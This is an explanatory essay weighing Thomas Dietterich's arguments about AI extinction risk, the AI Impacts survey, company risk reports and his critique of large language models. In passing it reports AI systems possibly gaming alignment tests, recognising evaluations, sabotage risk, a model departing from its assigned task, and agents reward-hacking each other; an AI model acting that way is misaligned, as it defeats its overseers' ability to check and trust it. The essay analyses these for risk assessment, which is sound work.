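Dietterich also objected that "it's very hard to do any assessment of existential threats". He mentioned climate change and synthetic biology and said he did not know which threats were more likely. He had learned from ecologists that every species goes extinct with probability one, so the only question is when. That is true, but the signatories were worried about the timing.

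His view that the risk is hard to assess fits his other calls for research. In 2015 he and Horvitz asked computer scientists to investigate the loss of control of machine intelligence even if they thought the risk was very small, and in 2024 he asked for money to study each risk carefully. His view is harder to reconcile with his claim about distraction, because calling one threat a distraction from another means ranking them, which he had just said he could not do.

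He could reply that fraud is already happening and people know how to work on it. Those are reasonable grounds for setting priorities when the larger risk is unknown. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial against AI "doomsday" talk, relies on a different rule: the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Under that rule, not knowing the probability is a reason to keep investigating. Sanmay Das, another computer scientist in the AIhub discussion, was willing to rank the threats and placed AI below nuclear war, biotechnology and climate change, though he said he questioned himself when people he greatly respected disagreed.

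Three years later, the risk is still hard to assess. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that it was generous to call the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". The field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control, and when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the test. She also reported that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk is urgent enough to justify slowing AI development. They draw the opposite conclusion from Dietterich's in 2023, despite facing much the same uncertainty.

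### The argument from motive

Dietterich also asked who gained from the warnings. He said that both documents came from organisations that depend mainly on donors worried about existential threats, and that they were "exactly like fundraising letters that I get from politicians". He also raised the suspicion, which he attributed to "many critics", that companies such as OpenAI might profit if the alarm led to regulations that kept out competitors. He said that he did not know the people involved and could not easily judge their motives. He believed Hinton and Bengio were genuinely concerned, but felt the others might be exploiting them.

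Asking about motive is useful when a claim rests on somebody's word. If a company warns that its own technology is dangerous but offers no evidence, listeners should ask what it stands to gain. Its motives can't show that the warning is false, and they matter less when anyone can check the reasons for it.

Dietterich accepted that Hinton and Bengio, two of the field's most respected researchers, signed out of sincere concern. This weakens his objection about other people's motives, because the two could have been exploited and still have been right.

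The motive was also unclear. The critics whom Dietterich cited thought the companies wanted regulation because it would shut out rivals. Das suggested that some people kept extinction in the news to prevent regulation. If the letter fits both explanations, it is poor evidence for either. Later events count somewhat against the cynical reading of the companies. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported by September 2026 slowing some of their training to improve safety. A company that only wanted to hold back its competitors would have little reason to do that.

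Dietterich had taken money from the same donors. The Future of Life Institute had funded his work on anomaly detection and helped to fund his benchmark with Hendrycks. That research is no less sound because its funders worried about extinction, and the source of funding shouldn't count against the letters either. Scientists who study near-term risks also have an interest in where grants go.

### The survey he declined

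In early 2024 newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The figure came from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 the group had written to every author it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. Most were offered a $50 reward.

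Grace and colleagues assigned each respondent at random to one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| Probability that … | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

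Dietterich was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He explained why in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He liked some of the questions but thought many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. More broadly, he thought the survey was about how much to worry, and he saw a need instead for careful analysis of each risk and policies to reduce it.

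He was right about the assumption, but it matters less than he suggested. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that such machines would be built when judging how good or bad they would be for humanity, and the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance that such machines will ever be built should halve that figure. But the three questions in the table do not contain the assumption, and their medians were no lower.

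The survey was also broader than he described. Of the scenarios listed, respondents worried most about the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, a threat he had said talk of extinction obscured. Eighty-six per cent thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

His doubt about the quality of the answers was better founded. He did not believe that most people who answer such surveys were doing "a careful risk analysis", and the table supports him. Extinction through a failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI of any kind, yet its median was twice as high. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The respondents could also underestimate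 how fast AI would progress. They expected machines to take about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, but a machine found the new 3SUM algorithm three years later.

A survey will exaggerate concern if sceptics like Dietterich refuse to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, gave several reasons to think that such refusals had little effect. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought about that impact "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the risk was still 5 per cent.

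That last check makes it very unlikely that people already worried about AI produced the headline number, but it also helps Dietterich's case. The survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this". If people who have barely considered a question give the same median answer as everyone else, the number probably doesn't reflect much analysis.

Grace told Scientific American that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. In the FAQ she added that the survey answers disproved the common belief that nobody in the field was worried, and that policymakers have to act on somebody's guesses in any case. Like Dietterich, she thought the best response to such rough estimates was often urgent, dedicated analysis.

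### The analysis he asked for

Some of that analysis now exists, and much of it comes from the companies. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

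Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is far closer to what Dietterich wanted than any poll. The company breaks its case into separate claims that critics can challenge one by one. On misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, it argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known faults would do little harm, and that they are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive fault it has missed. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

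METR staff Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In an earlier review of the February 2026 edition, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk.

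The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing. METR saw much more for its November assessment, but Anthropic's redactions kept much of that evidence from the public. The company said it made them to avoid speeding up other developers. Dietterich's argument from motive is stronger here than it was against the letters, because Anthropic has a large financial interest in the conclusion and outsiders cannot check much of the evidence.

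The reports cover particular models over short periods and do not address the chance of extinction. Researchers writing in Scientific American addressed it directly by trying to disprove the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all. Their test is clear, but it leaves out futures in which people survive and permanently lose control.

Cotra says that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is among the researchers who think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing its development soon. Dietterich distrusted expert judgement as evidence, but Christiano's view is compatible with the METR review. If the risk was low in July mainly because the models were not capable enough, it will rise as they improve unless better safeguards are developed in time.

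Dietterich's latest easily found comments on extinction are from early 2024, and none from 2025 or 2026 have turned up. His views on the company reports and the calls to slow down are therefore unknown.

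## What did he say was wrong with large language models, and was he right?

In 2023, the year of the two extinction letters, Dietterich began giving a talk on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system that had prompted the letters. LLMs are neural networks that learn to predict text, and today's chatbots and AI agents are built on them. He presented his case in a video, *What's wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead* (Dietterich, 2023), which went online that July. According to an unsigned blog post, *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence After ChatGTP*, he was making much the same case in a Johns Hopkins seminar by May 2025.

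He was also chief scientist of BigML, a machine-learning company. Its blog summarised the talk in *What's Wrong with LLMs*, a post by atakancetinsoy that ended with an invitation to become a customer. This is not a reason to discount his argument, just as the donors were not a reason to discount the letters.

In his slides *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*, Dietterich (2024) called LLMs "our first case of creating a broadly-knowledgeable AI system". They could converse on almost any subject, summarise documents, write code and pick up new tasks from a few examples. But they also gave false and contradictory answers, and sometimes dangerous or offensive ones. They were expensive to train and run, and their answers were hard to trace to a source. Facts were hard to correct because they were spread across the network's weights. LLMs knew little about things that are hard to put into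 words, such as how objects fit together in space, and they were bad at planning and reasoning.

He criticized LLMs for particular failures that researchers can measure. He did not argue that a machine can never understand anything, and he held that even very narrow abilities count as understanding. He wrote an essay on machine understanding in 2019 and discussed it on a podcast, TWIML's *What Does it Mean for a Machine to “Understand”?* (2019).

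### The diagnosis

Dietterich thought these problems had a common cause. He argued that an LLM is a statistical model of a knowledge base rather than a knowledge base itself. A knowledge base stores facts that a program can look up, add or correct, while a statistical model stores patterns in those facts. That makes it useful for other jobs, like flagging a person's recorded age of 2023 as a probable error.

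He illustrated the difference with a table of four business executives and the states they work in. Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Marc Benioff are in California, and Phil Knight is in Oregon. Karen Lynch is not in the table, so a database queried for her state returns "unknown". A statistical model uses only the proportions in the table, so it gives California a probability of 75 per cent and Oregon 25 per cent. The correct answer, Rhode Island, gets no probability. Dietterich's insect classifier had made the same kind of mistake with twigs.

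The example makes LLMs look worse than they are. A real model learns from a lot of text about individual people, so if it has learned the particular fact, it does not have to guess from overall proportions. A system that gives California a probability of 75 per cent could also reply that it is not sure instead of answering "California", provided its probabilities are reliable.

Dietterich pointed out that companies make large language models (LLMs) less reliable through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. This makes offensive answers rarer, but he noted that it seriously damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. So some of an LLM's overconfidence comes from how companies finish training it, not from its being a statistical model.

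### Rare answers and false ones

Dietterich's best evidence for the diagnosis came from *Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023). They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do worse on rare tasks than on equally difficult common ones. They also expected it to do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely string of words, even if the task has only one correct answer and likelihood should not matter.

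*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly decoded a message in a simple cipher 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent of the time when it was an improbable string of words. Dietterich called this tendency to substitute a likelier answer for the true one "auto-correcting the world".

Training models to reason reduced the problem but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The model was much less sensitive to how common a task was, though the effect returned on harder tasks. Its performance also still depended on how probable the answer was.

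Dietterich cited OpenAI's own technical report, which he read as showing that GPT-4 gave false answers to 40 per cent of questions designed to trip it up. AAAI's *Future of AI Research* (2025), written by a panel that included Dietterich, says that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly answered fewer than half the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions.

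That figure measures how much the models know more than how often they make things up. A model that replies "I don't know" also fails to give the correct answer, even though Dietterich wanted that reply in the Karen Lynch example. The o1 and SimpleQA results date from 2024, so they show that his complaint still applied after GPT-4, but not how far it applies to the models of late 2026.

### Planning and mathematics

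LLMs have improved much more at planning. Dietterich relied on a 2023 paper by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, which tested GPT-4 on problems from Blocksworld, a standard planning test that involves rearranging a few coloured blocks into a given stack. With one worked example to follow, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems (34 per cent), as checked by a program called VAL. Of the 50 people given one problem each, 39 (78 per cent) solved it. GPT-4 solved 14 per cent of problems about moving packages by truck and aeroplane.

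The researchers then replaced the words in the problems with unrelated ones, so that "pickup" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". This makes no difference to ordinary planning software, because the logic is the same. Without a worked example, the number of problems GPT-4 solved fell from 210 to 1. Valmeekam and colleagues took this as strong evidence that GPT-4 was matching patterns and not reasoning.

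Dietterich was more encouraged by GPT-4's results when it had help from VAL, which identified the errors in a failed plan so that GPT-4 could try again, up to 15 times. The researchers tested this on 50 problems of each kind that GPT-4 had already failed. With this help, it solved 82 per cent of those in Blocksworld and 70 per cent of those about packages, but only 10 per cent of those with disguised words.

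The checker had to be reliable. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reports that when a second LLM checked the plans, the pair solved 55 of 100 Blocksworld problems, only slightly more than one LLM solved without any checking. The second LLM often misjudged the plans. This supports Dietterich's view that asking a model to criticise its own output does not fix the underlying fault.

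Newer models can plan without such help. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) tested models without tools on 360 newly written problems of eight kinds. The old Blocksworld tests had at most five blocks, while the new ones had up to 477.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
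| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem even with random names, so similar problems in its training data may have helped it. But on the four kinds it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than before, so memory cannot explain most of its success.

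Conventional planners still have some important advantages over LLMs. They run on a single processor core and usually finish within seconds, while LLMs need large clusters of specialised chips. Conventional planners are also clearly better at finding the shortest plan. An LLM's plan is not guaranteed to be valid, so Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to reject invalid ones. The lack of a guarantee matters for the power grids and self-driving cars that Dietterich had worried about in his presidential address.

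Models have advanced at least as far in mathematics. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd reported in October 2026 that they had scored 94 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32 per cent by the end of the year. The machine that found the new 3SUM algorithm did more than any benchmark requires, because nobody knew that such an algorithm existed.

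Dietterich's slide about "poor planning and reasoning skills" was therefore right about GPT-4 but is wrong about the best models now. The way the models improved also counts against his larger argument that these faults called for a different kind of system. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement mainly to training for reasoning, and the models in their test worked alone.

His diagnosis holds up better for facts than for planning. A planning problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can make up for poor first guesses by reasoning longer. But if a model has never learned where Karen Lynch works, it cannot find out by reasoning. It has to look the answer up or tell the user that it does not have it.

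### The modular alternative

Dietterich proposed dividing the work of an LLM among separate parts. One would handle language, while others would hold common sense, facts about the world and memories of particular events, or do the planning and formal reasoning. A supervising part would coordinate them and check that what the system was about to say was acceptable. He based the idea partly on evidence from neuroscience that different regions of the brain do these jobs.

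He described the store of facts in the most detail. It would be a knowledge graph, a network of short statements that each link two things. For example, one statement links the Las Vegas television station KTNV to its owner, the E. W. Scripps Company. Engineers could record where each statement came from and correct it without retraining anything.

In a conversation, the system would also keep a "situation model" of what each side believes and wants. It would go through these steps at each turn:

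1. It updates the situation model to take account of what the person has just said.
2. It extends its own plan for the conversation.
3. It retrieves the relevant facts from the graph.
4. It puts its reply into words.

Between 2010 and 2018 a system called NELL tried to build such a graph automatically by extracting statements from the web, weighing the evidence for each and inferring new relationships. Dietterich wanted researchers to try again, this time using LLMs to read the documents.

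The slides credit the design with "no hallucinations", meaning that it would not make up false statements as LLMs do. That claim is too strong, because an LLM that misread a document would put a false statement into the graph, and the system would then repeat it with a source attached. Dietterich had argued in 2017 that no model of the world is complete, and that applies to a knowledge graph too. The system can return "unknown" when a fact is missing, but if it did so too often, it would lose the breadth that he admired in LLMs.

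He acknowledged that people disagree about what is true, that evidence can be inconclusive, and that spammers would try to corrupt the graph. He also acknowledged that short statements cannot easily express general rules or processes such as water filling a container. Oregon State University's abstract for *What's wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead* expressed the belief that a modular system could fix all the faults of LLMs. The slides were more cautious and listed planning failures and non-linguistic knowledge as still "unaddressed" by the parts he had described.

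Companies have adopted some of this by adding parts to LLMs. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for relevant documents and the LLM then answers from them. According to the AAAI report, by early 2025 this was the second main method of improving accuracy, after further training. Developers also connected models to calculators, databases and formal planners, and Amazon offered a service that checks a model's answers against logical rules.

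Dietterich knew about most of these methods and regarded them as workarounds. Retrieval lets engineers update documents without retraining the LLM, and it makes citing sources easier. But what the LLM learned in training can interfere with what it retrieves, and an attacker can plant misleading text in the documents. He cited a 2023 evaluation of four AI search services, in which the retrieved documents did not fully support 48.5 per cent of the sentences in the answers, and 25.5 per cent of the cited documents were irrelevant.

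Adding modules helps some language models plan, but not others. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a method built around PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. GPT-5.4 did far better with the method than alone, solving every problem in three of four sets and more than 90 per cent in the fourth. The smaller GPT-5-mini's average rose from 77 to 92 per cent. But Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent with or without the method, so these results do not support the idea that good planning requires modules.

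The more radical part of Dietterich's proposal was to remove factual knowledge from the language model altogether, whereas retrieval and tools leave it in place and add to it. Nobody has shown that removing it would work at scale.

### The AAAI panel

Many of Dietterich's colleagues shared his doubts about LLMs. In March 2025 the AAAI published the panel's report on the future of AI research. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the panel's 24 members, who also included Horvitz and Stuart Russell, covered 17 topics. Dietterich did not chair the chapters on reasoning, factual accuracy or agents, so their wording is not necessarily his.

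The panel also surveyed the AAAI's community and received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Seventy-six per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and this was the result that made the news. Fortune (2025) contrasted it with the views of company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said that AGI could come as early as 2026.

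Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said the question was about scaling up LLMs, but it covered all current approaches. The question also wasn't about how soon AGI would arrive, so someone could expect AGI within a few years and still think it needed one new idea. It is hard to say whether later progress has proved the majority wrong, because people can disagree about whether training models to reason was a new idea or an extension of existing ones.

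The 76 per cent probably represents fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only about 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent answered those on AI with a physical body. Dietterich's doubt about how carefully people answer such surveys applies here too, even though this result supports his argument.

Russell and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety, which disagreed with what Dietterich had said in 2023. It warned against an "artificial schism" between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future ones. It also questioned the suspicion, which he had passed on from other critics, that companies benefit from a story in which their technology ends humanity.

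### AI agents

In August 2025 Dietterich joined another AIhub discussion, about "agentic AI", a popular term for LLMs that carry out tasks. He thought much of it had nothing to do with agents. An LLM can hold only a fairly small amount in short-term memory before the items start to interfere with one another, so engineers split a job into several LLM calls and chain them together. He compared this to ordinary software engineering and mentioned DSPy, a tool in which a programmer specifies each step's inputs and outputs and the software then tunes the prompts. He said such systems "don't have autonomy any more than a regular computer program does".

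This is a fair description of a fixed chain of calls, but not of the strongest systems of 2026. The model that found the 3SUM algorithm departed from its assigned task, and no programmer had planned its steps.

Dietterich still worried about what these programs might do together. Researchers have long known about reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Dietterich imagined two agents in effect hacking each other's rewards until "the whole dynamics blows up", and said people were not prepared for it.

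Sanmay Das had just given an example that did not involve an LLM. Two booksellers used bots to set the price of an old biology textbook. One bot charged 10 per cent more than its rival, and the other charged 99 per cent of the highest price. Each round therefore raised the price by about 9 per cent (1.1 × 0.99 = 1.089), until the book cost $17 million. The example illustrates well what Dietterich and Horvitz had argued in 2015, that a system does not have to be very intelligent to cause trouble.

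When the roboticist Sabine Hauert suggested that narrower agents might be easier to verify, Dietterich agreed. He said that making each component narrow enough to reason about was "almost the only way we can hope to prove the correctness of the system". He also asked how anyone would test a broad agent if researchers built one.

His question is good, but what happened to the textbook's price counts against his answer. Both bots were very narrow, and each followed a rule that anyone could check by hand. The price rose out of control only because the two rules interacted, so a proof that each bot worked as intended would not have revealed the fault.
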